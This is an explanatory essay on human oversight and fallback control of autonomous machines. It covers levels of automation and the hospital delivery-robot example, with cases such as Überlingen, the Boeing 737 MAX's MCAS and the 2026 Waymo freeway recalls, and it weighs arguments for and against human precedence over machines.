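# Human Oversight and Fallback Control for Dependence on Autonomous Machines

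## Autonomous machines and the ways people oversee them

An autonomous machine selects and carries out actions for a period without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft on autopilot, warehouse robots, robot vacuum cleaners and some weapons. The period may be a second, as when a car brakes by itself, or many hours. People are almost always still involved, whether by setting a destination, watching a screen, approving a step or answering an alarm. Human oversight means monitoring a machine with the authority and the means to correct, override or stop it. Overriding a machine means cancelling or replacing what it is doing.

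A hospital might use a wheeled robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. A nurse orders medicines through the robot and unloads them when it arrives. The robot steers itself on ordinary runs, but a technician in another city watches thirty such robots on screens and can drive any of them with a joystick. The manufacturer wrote the robot's software, set its top speed and sends out updates.

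### The engineering sense of autonomy

In moral philosophy, autonomy means self-government. Kant used the word for a will that gives itself the law it acts on, and he held that this capacity makes people answerable for what they do. Engineers claim far less when they use the word. When they call a hospital delivery robot autonomous, they mean that it gets from the pharmacy to the ward with nobody steering, which anyone can confirm by watching it. This use of the word leaves open whether the robot is free or could deserve blame.

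Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, explain why the two senses of autonomy are easily confused. Words such as "autonomy" and "responsibility" developed for human agents in human societies, so people who apply them to robots can slip from describing what a machine does to making claims about what ought to be. To avoid this, Funk and Coeckelbergh sort tools by how much of an action the human body still supplies. With a hand axe, a person supplies the energy, the movement and the purpose, and checks the result. A weaving machine has its own source of energy and takes over some of the routine. Robots also handle part of the problem solving, and the more advanced ones set some of their own aims. Funk and Coeckelbergh imagine a household robot that registers how often its owner forgets the door key and starts memory games with him. People still monitor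 that robot and step in when it malfunctions. Funk and Coeckelbergh place total autonomy at the top of the ordering and regard it as science fiction.

The ordering is descriptive at every level, so a high place on it does not give a machine moral standing. A sceptic could reply that a machine that chose enough of its own aims would also deserve to be called autonomous in the moral sense, and the scheme leaves open where that point would lie. The delivery robot is far from that point because people chose its purpose, even though it picks its own route.

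### Supervisory control, and where the human stands in the loop

Engineers call the usual arrangement between a person and an autonomous machine supervisory control. The person gives instructions from time to time and receives progress reports. A computer at the machine runs the control loop, in which it senses, acts, senses the result and corrects.

Undersea work was an early setting for supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, murky water and communication delays made an arm hard to steer from the surface, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. Supervisory control was a compromise between steering the arm by hand and leaving it to work alone. To take a nut off a bolt, for example,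 the operator enters a short program that tells the arm to grip the nut, give it half a turn and pull gently. If the arm's sensors register resistance above a set level, the nut is still on the thread and the program repeats. Otherwise, the arm puts the nut in a box. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with the joystick. A communication delay still slows the operator's commands, but it doesn't disturb the turning and pulling, because the feedback for those movements stays on the sea bed.

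The delivery robot works the same way, except that several people share the operator's role. The nurse gives the order, the manufacturer wrote most of the program years earlier, and the technician watches and intervenes while also overseeing twenty-nine other robots.

Writers on weapons, and now on automation generally, describe a human supervisor as in, on or out of the loop. A human is in the loop when the machine cannot act until a person approves, on the loop when the machine acts by itself but a person can intervene, and out of the loop when no person is involved. All three terms apply to the delivery robot. The nurse is in the loop when the robot's medicine drawer opens, because it opens only when she holds her badge to it. The technician is on the loop while the robot drives along the corridor, because he can halt it. Everyone is out of the loop when a child runs out in front of the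 robot and it brakes in a fraction of a second. The terms therefore describe particular decisions, and a sales brochure's promise of "a human in the loop" means little unless the brochure specifies the decision.

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, also use "out of the loop" to describe someone who has stopped following what the machine is doing and so cannot readily take over. By mid-afternoon, the technician may be out of the loop in this sense even though his job description puts him on the loop. His assigned role alone does not determine whether he has meaningful human control, which requires that the machine respond to human reasons and that its acts be traceable to a person who understands them.

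### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report is best known for its ten-step scale from doing a job by hand to handing it over completely. The original table filled three pages, so most later writers use a condensed version. Here is that version, applied to the delivery robot standing at a blocked corridor.

| Level | What the computer does | The robot at a blocked corridor |
|---|---|---|
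| 1 | Offers no assistance | Stops; the technician works out a route |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Displays every open route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Displays the three shortest |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Displays one detour, which the technician may ignore |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Waits at the junction for a yes |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto | Leaves after ten seconds unless the technician objects |
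| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Takes the detour and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Takes the detour; the technician can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it so decides | Sends a notice only if its software rates the detour as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the human | Takes the detour and accepts no query |

Up to level 5, a person has to choose or approve the action. At level 6, the machine goes ahead unless a person vetoes the action before a deadline. From level 7 upward, the machine decides before anyone knows about it, and levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the human gets to know. The scale therefore combines two measures, who decides and who finds out. It doesn't cover what happens after the decision. At level 7, the technician might still halt the robot halfway through its detour if he reads the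 notice and has a working stop button.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an American study of how far to automate controllers' work, reprinted the ten levels with a warning that they mark relative, qualitative differences, so a robot at level 8 is not twice as automated as one at level 4. The Council also objected that the scale fits only the choice of an action. Software for controllers can pick out the aircraft most likely to conflict, combine their positions, headings and speeds into a time to contact, and attach a degree of confidence to the result, all without choosing what to do. The Council therefore added a separate scale for information, and a scale with only two levels for carrying out the choice. For example, a controller who accepts a suggested instruction can either read it to the pilot over the radio or send it with one keystroke.

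In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version that became standard. It divides a task into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, acting) and lets each have its own level of automation. In *Automation*, a chapter of their textbook on human-computer interaction, Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) match these functions to a simple model of how a person handles information, from sensing through perception and decision to response. They separate deciding from analysing by whether costs and values are involved. The robot's software is analysing when it predicts that a corridor will stay blocked for ten minutes, and deciding when it then sends the robot past sleeping patients because a late painkiller counts as a greater harm than disturbing them. The code therefore contains somebody's ranking of the two harms, even if nobody wrote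 it down as one.

Rating each function separately shows how one machine can rank both high and low on the same task. In the handover of a medicine that needs to stay cold, the robot ranks high on gathering information, because its sensors automatically log the temperature of every drawer. It ranks fairly high on analysis, because it flags a dose that has been too warm for too long. It ranks low on deciding, because the nurse judges whether to give the dose or send it back, and lowest on acting, because she lifts the medicine out by hand. On the same trip, the robot ranks high on all four functions when it drives down an empty corridor. A single autonomy rating would hide which steps still fall to the nurse, which is what she most needs to know.

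The National Research Council tied the level of automation for decisions to uncertainty and risk. A computer may pass an aircraft on to the next controller because the consequences are predictable. An instruction to a pilot has less certain effects, since the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly, so the Council wanted such decisions kept at the lower levels. By that rule, the decision to detour through a service tunnel could be made at level 7, and the decision to detour through intensive care at level 5 or below. The rule seems sound when there is time to think, but it works poorly in the case of the child in the corridor, where the risk is high and a request for approval would come too late.

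### Authority, ability, knowledge and responsibility

The levels describe how a person and a machine divide a task, but they leave out much about the people. Four things need separate names.

Authority is the right to decide what happens, including the right to change who is in control. A hospital might let a nurse give the robot orders but allow only the technician to switch it to joystick driving. Ability is having the means to make something happen, which requires time and tools as well as skill. Knowledge covers both the situation and the machine, including what is going on in the room and why the robot just did what it did. Responsibility means having a duty to see to something and being answerable afterward for how it turned out.

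Suppose the robot stops across the doorway of a treatment room and locks its wheels. Inside, a patient's heart has just stopped, and the resuscitation team is coming down the corridor. Hospital policy gives the nurse authority to order the robot out of the way, but she cannot move it herself because it weighs as much as two people and the brakes hold. The technician has the ability to release the brakes and drive it clear in five seconds, but his screen shows a stop code and a close view of a door frame, with no sign of the patient. The nurse knows about the emergency, while only the manufacturer's engineers know that this stop code usually means glare from a polished floor and that the robot is safe to move. The purchase contract makes the manufacturer responsible for harm from faulty stops, but the manufacturer has nobody in the building.

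The best reason to distinguish authority, ability, knowledge and responsibility is that each can change without the others. Bolting a brake-release handle to the cabinet gives the nurse the ability, though she already had full authority. A second camera gives the technician knowledge. Rewriting the contract so that the hospital carries the liability shifts responsibility without changing anything in the corridor.

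*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024), a conference paper on cooperation between people and automated systems, stresses that capability, authority, control and responsibility should be consistent, and that the parties need enough awareness of the situation and consistent mental models, or working pictures of the system. Consistency can be expressed as a rule that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. The blocked doorway breaks this rule because the nurse has a right that she cannot exercise. Knowledge needs to be considered separately, because the technician might have both the ability and the authority to move the robot, yet an inquiry that blamed him for leaving it there would hold him to a duty he had no way of knowing about.

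### The last word and the backup

A hospital that buys the robot must decide which jobs to give it. Hornbæk and colleagues describe three policies: automate whatever a machine can do, give each job to whichever party does it best, or divide the jobs to save the most money. Any of these may leave people without final control, which the textbook calls the authority problem. Engineers often answer that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan, the same Sheridan behind the ten levels, reply that this principle holds in some contexts and fails in others, because human capabilities are limited and because authority and responsibility are linked. Their doubt carries some weight because it comes from within the field that did most to keep people in charge of machines.

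Final authority also doesn't help a nurse whose robot has broken down. Suppose the deliveries run well for two years, and the hospital lets its porters go and turns their storeroom into offices. Then one night the wireless network fails and every robot in the building stops. The nurse still has the right to decide about the medicines, but she cannot get them. She needs fallback control, meaning a person, device or procedure that takes over when the primary controller fails or reaches its limits. The porters were the obvious fallback, but the hospital let them go when it no longer seemed to need them.

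Two questions need separate answers. Who should have the last word when a person and an autonomous machine conflict? And what backup do people need once they depend on the machine?

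## What it means for humans to take precedence

Human precedence is the rule that when a human's decision conflicts with a machine's, the human's prevails. Applying the rule requires specifying which people can overrule which machines, on which actions and under what conditions. A hospital's promise that "staff can always overrule the robot" leaves most of this unspecified. For example, it is unclear whether a cleaner may send the robot back to the pharmacy or only make it wait while she mops.

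Two decisions conflict only when it is impossible to carry out both. If the delivery robot brakes for a child, its decision conflicts with the technician's if he is pushing the joystick forward at that moment, but not if he is looking at another screen and hasn't decided anything. Autonomous machines mostly act when no human has decided otherwise, so the rule that humans take precedence matters only occasionally, though often when something has already gone wrong.

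Precedence is a kind of authority, so a person can have it without being able to use it, as the nurse did at the blocked doorway. Her precedence would be effective only if her decision could be carried out in time and then stayed in force until she changed it. The second condition matters in two of the cases below.

### Four powers and the people who hold them

"Taking precedence" covers at least four powers. Suppose the hospital sets the delivery robot to wait ten seconds for an objection before it takes a detour, and the manufacturer fits a red stop button to the cabinet.

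| Power | What it lets a person do | Who holds it over the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Give the machine a task or change its task | The nurse and the technician |
| Veto | Block an action before it begins | The technician, for ten seconds |
| Override in progress | Cancel or replace an action already under way | The technician, with the joystick |
| Shutdown | End the machine's activity until someone restarts it | Anybody who can reach the button |

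A designer can grant any one of these powers without the others. A visitor can stop the robot but can't send it anywhere. The nurse can send it to any ward but can't steer it. If the hospital cut the ten seconds to zero, the technician would lose his veto but could still steer the robot with the joystick.

Designers tend to give people the power to stop a machine more freely than the power to direct it, because a needless stop usually wastes a few minutes, while a mistaken order could send morphine to the wrong ward. That reasoning holds only if the machine is safe when stopped. It fails for a robot in the doorway of a resuscitation room, and fails badly for an aircraft, where switching off a control system helps only if a pilot can fly without it.

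The human who takes precedence may be an operator, a passenger, a bystander or a public official, and their powers can differ. A robotaxi passenger chooses the destination and can ask the car to pull over, but cannot steer. The company that operates the car can rewrite its software. A pedestrian has no formal power over the car, but can normally make it brake by stepping into the road. A police officer directing traffic has a legal right to tell it where to go.

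Each power can also be absolute, with no exceptions, or hold only by default, until some stated condition applies. Whoever writes the exceptions has a good deal of power over everyone else on the list. For example, the technician might be able to drive the robot anywhere except into an obstacle that its sensors have detected. Similarly, a pilot generally controls the plane, but some fighter jets have automatic ground-collision avoidance, which steers them away from terrain when the pilot does not react.

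### Überlingen and the collision warning

On the night of 1 July 2002, a passenger Tupolev 154 and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. Both carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which exchanges signals with equipment on nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will meet. If a collision looks close, the two aircraft's units coordinate their instructions, called resolution advisories, so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. On these aircraft, TCAS could only give the instructions by voice and on a display, and the pilots had to carry them out.

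The air traffic controller, who worked for the Swiss company Skyguide, noticed the conflict late. He told the Tupolev crew to "descend Flight Level 350, expedite, I have crossing traffic", according to the cockpit recording quoted in AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing crew descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and a colleague answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see either advisory, repeated his order. The Tupolev was still descending when its TCAS issued an advisory for a steeper climb, eight seconds before the collision. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

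A crew that believed humans should always prevail over machines would have done what the Tupolev crew did. The controller, who had authority over the airspace, had given them a clear order, and TCAS contradicted it. But the TCAS instruction was based on information the controller lacked. The two planes' units had coordinated which plane would climb and which would descend, while the controller didn't know that the Boeing was already descending and was badly placed to find out. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, describes him working two screens with his phones out of order and some of his radar and warning systems offline without his knowledge.

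The humans also did not agree on a single decision that could take precedence. The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend, its copilot had doubts, and the Boeing's pilots had chosen to follow their own machine. Ranking humans above machines does not resolve a disagreement between two humans, and in this case the machine's instruction supported one of them.

The investigators put much of the blame on Skyguide. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that they also criticised ambiguous rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets flying standards, which regulators and manufacturers had read in different ways. The BFU argued that all crews should comply with an advisory at once, then tell the controller. It reasoned that the system makes sense only if crews everywhere comply, since an advisory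 to climb protects nobody if the other aircraft climbs too. It also held that checking with the controller first could use up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre. In a passage FlightGlobal quotes, the bureau accepted that a crew might therefore have to depart from a controller's instructions on vertical separation.

ICAO's rules now give the advisory priority over the controller's instructions. Once a crew reports that it is following an advisory, the controller stops giving instructions that would change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. This priority is a default, because a pilot may decline an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, for instance by causing a stall.

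People have given TCAS precedence over the controller for one kind of decision, though on these aircraft the pilot is still physically able to disobey it. During the critical half minute, the rule requires the pilot to follow the machine's decision even against the order of the controller, who would normally be in charge of the airspace. Humans still take precedence in the sense that they wrote the rule and can repeal it.

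Pilots sometimes disobey collision-avoidance advisories. On 10 June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of each other. Swiss investigators attributed the incident to a controller's clearance and to a crew that first followed its advisory and then switched to the controller's instructions, according to findings that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum. International rules had by then given the advisory priority over the controller for years.

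### Airbus and Boeing flight controls

At Überlingen, the machine could only advise. On an Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's sidestick movements as requests and work out how to move the control surfaces. In normal operation, they prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, loading it beyond 2.5 times the force of gravity with the flaps up, or raising the nose so far that the wings stall. Engineers call these hard limits, and the pilot cannot exceed them by pulling harder on the sidestick.

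Boeing's 777, which entered service in 1995, also has electronic flight controls, but with soft limits. When a pilot rolls past about 35 degrees, the computers make the control wheel push back, and the column gets heavier as the aircraft slows toward a stall. If the pilot keeps pushing or pulling, the aircraft still carries out the manoeuvre. The resistance warns the pilot that the aircraft is leaving its normal range and makes it unlikely that the pilot will take it there by accident.

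Pilots of both aircraft can command almost all the time. They differ only at the edge of the permitted range, where the Boeing pilot can override the computer with physical force and the Airbus pilot cannot. Engineers chose the Airbus's 67-degree bank limit, and regulators accepted it, years before the flight. When a hard limit like this stops a pilot, the decision that prevails is therefore also a human one, so it would be misleading to say that Boeing trusts pilots and Airbus trusts computers. The people who set the limit had plenty of time to think but couldn't see the situation. Whether their decision or the pilot's should prevail depends on the merits of precedence and can't be settled by its definition alone.

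Hard limits also depend on the sensors that measure how close the aircraft is to them. In November 2014, two of the three sensors that measure the angle of the airflow froze on a Lufthansa A321, a longer version of the A320, as it climbed out of Bilbao. The two frozen sensors gave matching readings, so the computers discarded the correct reading from the third. The computers then wrongly calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall and lowered the nose, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet. The captain stopped the descent by holding his sidestick well back, but this did not stop the computers from using the false readings. After consulting the airline's engineers, the crew switched off one of the units that supplied air data, which took the computers out of their normal mode and removed the faulty protection.

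The crew could not override the limit with the sidestick, so they got around it by shutting down a unit. They needed to know which unit to switch off, and they needed enough altitude to have time to find out.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had older controls that mechanically linked the pilots' hands to the control surfaces, but it also had new software that could move a large surface without a command from them. Its engines were bigger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to compensate. When a sensor showed the nose too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so it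 could not check for a wrong reading by comparing the two.

The pilots nominally had an override and a shutdown. A thumb switch on the control wheel stopped the movement and reversed it, and a pair of cutout switches between the seats disconnected the electric motor that moved the tail. But five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switch, MCAS could start again if the sensor still gave a high reading. Pulling back on the column, which interrupted automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, did not stop MCAS. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

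On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS soon after a Lion Air flight left Jakarta. The captain countered it more than twenty times, but each correction held for only a few seconds. After he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. The aircraft had had the same fault on its previous flight, but that crew, with a third pilot riding in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta.

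In the second crash, on 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight went down shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the total for both crashes to 346. This crew had guidance that Boeing issued after the first accident, and they used the cutout switches. But by then the aircraft was flying so fast, with its tail so far out of position, that they could not turn the hand wheel meant to replace the motor. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

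The pilots always had formal precedence over MCAS. They could interrupt it whenever they liked, and a crew had shown the day before the first crash that the cutout switches worked. But an override doesn't give pilots precedence in any useful sense if the machine can cancel it five seconds later. The Lion Air captain overrode MCAS repeatedly, and each time the software reversed his correction. Shutting the system down would have lasted longer, but he would have had to diagnose a system he had never heard of while alarms were going off. The Ethiopian crew knew more and still couldn't regain control, because the shutdown removed the powered trim along with MCAS and left them with a wheel they couldn't turn.

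Boeing's revised software, which American regulators approved in November 2020, changed each of these points. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once for each high reading. It can no longer move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

The crashes don't support either Boeing's philosophy or hard limits very well, though people sometimes cite them as an argument for one against the other. Airbus pilots learn the hard limits in training and know that the stick won't override them. Boeing had long advertised the pilot's final authority, yet it told pilots about this exception on the MAX only after the first crash.

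### Waymo and the police

The pilots in these cases were sitting at the controls. A police officer on a freeway, by contrast, has to override a driverless car from outside it, and the car has to recognize that the officer has the authority to give it orders.

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that others could clear debris. In a traffic break, or rolling road block, one or more patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). A car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, tried to pass anyway. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*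 (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

Traffic law ranks an officer's directions above lights, signs and the ordinary rules of the road, so the officers had a clear right to hold the car back. In the end, a patrol car in its path held it back, but a fallen tree would have done the same. An override differs from a physical block because the machine treats a person's action as an order, and it should work before anyone has to put a vehicle in the way.

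The footage spread widely, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways mainly because they kept driving into active construction zones. Three had done so on 5 November. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes a DMV spokesperson who called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" for this reason. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV's statement cited the traffic break as a second incident and noted that the trouble had returned after Waymo took corrective measures over similar incidents in May. The restriction took effect on 11 November and lasts until Waymo satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problems.

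The construction zones raise the same issue as the road block, because the cones mark the highway authority's order to stay out of the lane, and that order still applies when the workers are out of sight. Waymo's filing for an earlier construction-zone recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the incursions to two possible faults. The car might fail to recognise the zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Better cameras could help with the first fault but would do little for the second, in which the software may detect the closure and still rank it below something else. Either fault can cause human precedence to fail, and an officer watching from a patrol car could not tell which had occurred.

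Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers puts the number of vehicles in each at 4,488, apparently the whole fleet. The recall for closed freeway lanes followed eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury, and Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns intersections where someone directs traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then hid the officer from its sensors, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

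This car recognised the officer and followed the order, but treated it as over when the officer disappeared from view. A human driver knows that "stop" holds until the officer waves the car on. MCAS had a similar defect, since the pilot's correction lost its effect shortly after he released the switch. In both designs, a person's decision counted only while the machine was receiving it. Waymo finished updating the software for hand-directed intersections on 6 November, the same day as the incident on Interstate 280.

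Teaching cars to respond to more people raises the question, which Hogan asks, of what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that demands strong proof of identity will sometimes ignore real officers, who may be in plain clothes or standing in the dark. Accepting a yellow vest as proof wouldi give precedence to anyone who bought one. The four powers suggest a partial solution. Cars could obey a signal to stop from almost anybody, since a wrong stop usually does little harm, but require a uniform, a marked vehicle or confirmation from the company before going through a red light. However, a stranger who can stop any robotaxi by raising a hand can also trap the passenger inside.

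An opinion article in Streetsblog argues that federal standards should make manufacturers specify when a person with legitimate authority can override a car's normal behaviour. It says the standards should also define what remote helpers can make the car do, instead of leaving their powers open-ended. This seems right, but the May crash suggests that a standard also needs to specify how long an order lasts when the person who gave it is out of sight.

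California has tried another approach, in which the car doesn't have to recognise anyone. In April 2026 the state approved the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules require companies to respond to calls from police and other emergency officials within 30 seconds, and allow officials to electronically request that a company direct its fleet out of an area, or keep it out, within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Cars already inside the zone have to leave, and the state may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars violate the restriction, Sierra Daily News reports.

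The official's order thus goes to a company that can check who sent it, and the company passes it to its cars. This adds a delay, and a car going 60 miles an hour travels two miles in two minutes. An electronic zone therefore works much better for a burning building than for a patrol car weaving across the lanes just ahead.

The freeway ban also works through the company, and even more slowly, but it applies to every Waymo car in the state without requiring any of them to interpret a hand signal. The DMV has authority only within the state, but Waymo chose to suspend freeway rides in its other markets as well. It has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can once again override the car while it is driving.

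## Arguments for and against human precedence

Some accidents, such as Überlingen, seem to count against human precedence and others, such as the Lion Air crash, to support it, so the case for precedence has to rest on arguments. The main arguments for it are based on correctability, legitimacy and dignity, and the main arguments against it are based on reliability and moral competence. A further argument, that precedence keeps someone responsible for harm, depends on who is responsible for a machine's actions.

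### Correctability

1. Autonomous machines sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. People can recognise some of these failures when the machine cannot.
3. If a person who recognises a failure stops the machine, the result is usually better than if it carries on.
4. So people should be able to stop autonomous machines, even when the software rates its own action as correct.

In *A new control problem?*, Nyholm (2022) quotes an early version of this argument from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to be very sure they gave it the right purpose. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the danger to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. For example, a hospital might set its delivery robot's software to reward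 speed and then find the robot cutting through the room where families wait for news.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Nyholm discusses a case from another computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a highway says "stop" to a car that obeys every spoken order. The car halts in its lane and causes a major crash. Designers can reduce this risk by treating "stop" as a request to stop somewhere safe. Waymo's taxis have a Pull Over command that does this, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. But a car needs working software to find a safe place, so the command could fail in the emergencies the argument is about. A switch that cut the power would still work, though it might leave the car in a traffic lane.

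The argument also justifies only partial precedence. People can correct the robot with a veto, an override or a shutdown, without having the power to send it anywhere they like. Some corrections can also wait. If the robot regularly blocks the same fire door, the manufacturer can change its map. Only quick and irreversible harm requires someone who can intervene immediately, and people have the least time to judge in those cases.

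### Legitimacy

Suppose the robot's software never fails, and it correctly calculates that driving through a ward at 3 a.m. will spare patients elsewhere enough pain to outweigh the sleep lost on this ward. The patients there might still object that nobody asked them.

1. People who have to live under a decision should have some power to change it.
2. Autonomous machines make decisions that people have to live under.
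3. If a machine's decision always stands, those people have no power to change it.
4. So humans should be able to overrule the machine.

This argument would apply even to a perfect machine. Nyholm notes that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum counts control over one's environment, including the right to take part in politics, among the capabilities that are good in themselves. On that view, the patients lose something when they lose their say, even if the robot's route is the best one.

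The argument's final step is weak because "humans" is too broad. If the technician in another city overrules the robot, the patients have no more say than before. The argument supports giving power to the people affected, or to someone who answers to them. California's DMV answers to an elected government, so its freeway ban gave Californians some control over Waymo's cars without requiring human drivers.

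The patients waiting for painkillers are affected too, and they would probably favour the shortcut, so a single patient on the quiet ward can't claim a right to turn the robot back. Legitimacy requires a procedure for settling the disagreement, such as a hospital committee that includes patients. The argument from legitimacy has little bearing on who should prevail in a cockpit during the last half minute before a collision, as long as the public can change the rules beforehand. It is strongest against machines that nobody can withdraw from use.

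### Dignity

Some people believe that a person should make certain decisions, no matter how well a machine would make them. The clearest example is a decision to kill.

1. Anyone who decides to kill a person owes that person a judgment that weighs the value of their life.
2. Only someone who understands what it means to die can make that judgment.
3. Present machines do not understand this.
4. So a person, and not a machine, should decide whether to kill.

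One difficulty is that human decisions often don't include any such judgment. An officer with forty targets to approve and ten seconds for each can hardly weigh forty lives, while the people who write a weapon's targeting rules may have thought for months about whom it would kill. A defender of human precedence can reply that a human decision is necessary even if it isn't enough. That seems fair, but it means the officer needs time and information as well as precedence.

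A harder objection to the dignity argument is that machines might kill fewer bystanders. Suppose soldiers would kill ten bystanders in an attack, and a machine that chose its own targets would kill two. The other eight would presumably rather live than have a soldier weigh their deaths. Anyone who treats the dignity argument as absolute has to accept those eight deaths. Treating dignity as one strong reason among several is more plausible, but then a good enough safety record could outweigh it.

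The argument also supports only a requirement that a person approve before a machine kills. It doesn't give anyone the right to override the software and make the machine fire.

### Control over humanlike robots

These arguments assume that there is nothing wrong with controlling a machine, but Nyholm asks whether that is always true. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, while almost everyone regards one adult's control over another as bad in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. The value of control therefore depends on who controls whom or what.

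Nyholm argues that some machines extend the agency of the people who use them. A hospital pursues its own goals through its delivery robots, so keeping them under control is a kind of self-control, which may be good in itself as well as useful. He is more troubled by control over robots that look and behave like people. In 2021 Elon Musk presented a planned humanoid robot, the Tesla Bot, as weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun. Nyholm imagines a similar machine that looks like Erica, a robot that closely resembles a woman. He doubts that such robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he doesn't think that controlling one would wrong the robot. But he is concerned that it would represent something deeply wrong, one person's complete control over another.

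This creates a dilemma, because a humanlike robot that nobody controlled might be dangerous. Nyholm mainly advises against building humanlike robots without a strong reason. He accepts that there may be such a reason for Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children. He also suggests that people who control humanlike robots could do so in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

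It is unclear how much weight the symbolism should carry. If a lifelike robot nurse is about to give someone ten times the right dose, its human appearance is no reason to hesitate to stop it. The worry is stronger for everyday commands, as in a household where children shout orders at a lifelike female robot that never refuses. Someone might reply that this matters only if the children go on to treat real women worse, which is a question for psychologists. Nyholm's argument doesn't depend on the answer, since he thinks the representation can be objectionable in itself, but it offers little else to persuade readers who don't share that intuition. Even if he is right, his point mainly concerns how robots should look and how much obedience they should display, and it gives little reason to remove an emergency stop.

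### Reliability

1. The party that makes a decision better should have the final say over it.
2. At some tasks, machines make better decisions than people do.
3. If people can overrule the machines at those tasks, they will replace good decisions with worse ones.
4. So people should not take precedence at those tasks.

Millar and Kerr, in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, apply this reasoning to expert work. Their main example is Watson, which IBM adapted for medicine after it beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They report that the volume of medical evidence was doubling every five years, too fast for any doctor to keep up. Doctors are supposed to follow the evidence. If it showed that a machine diagnosed better than they did, they would have trouble justifying keeping control over diagnosis, because doing so could mean knowingly accepting worse results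 for patients.

Millar and Kerr write about machines that are unpredictable by design. A programmer may understand every line of Watson's code and still be unable to foresee its answers, because the answers also depend on a huge and changing body of data. Millar and Kerr compare these machines to human experts, who can't fully put their skills into rules either. For instance, scientists often fail to repeat an experiment from its published method until they have worked alongside someone who has done it. The comparison makes it harder to reject a machine just because nobody can explain its decisions. But unpredictability is also the first premise of the correctability argument, so the more unpredictable these machines are, the more reason there is to keep a way of stopping them.

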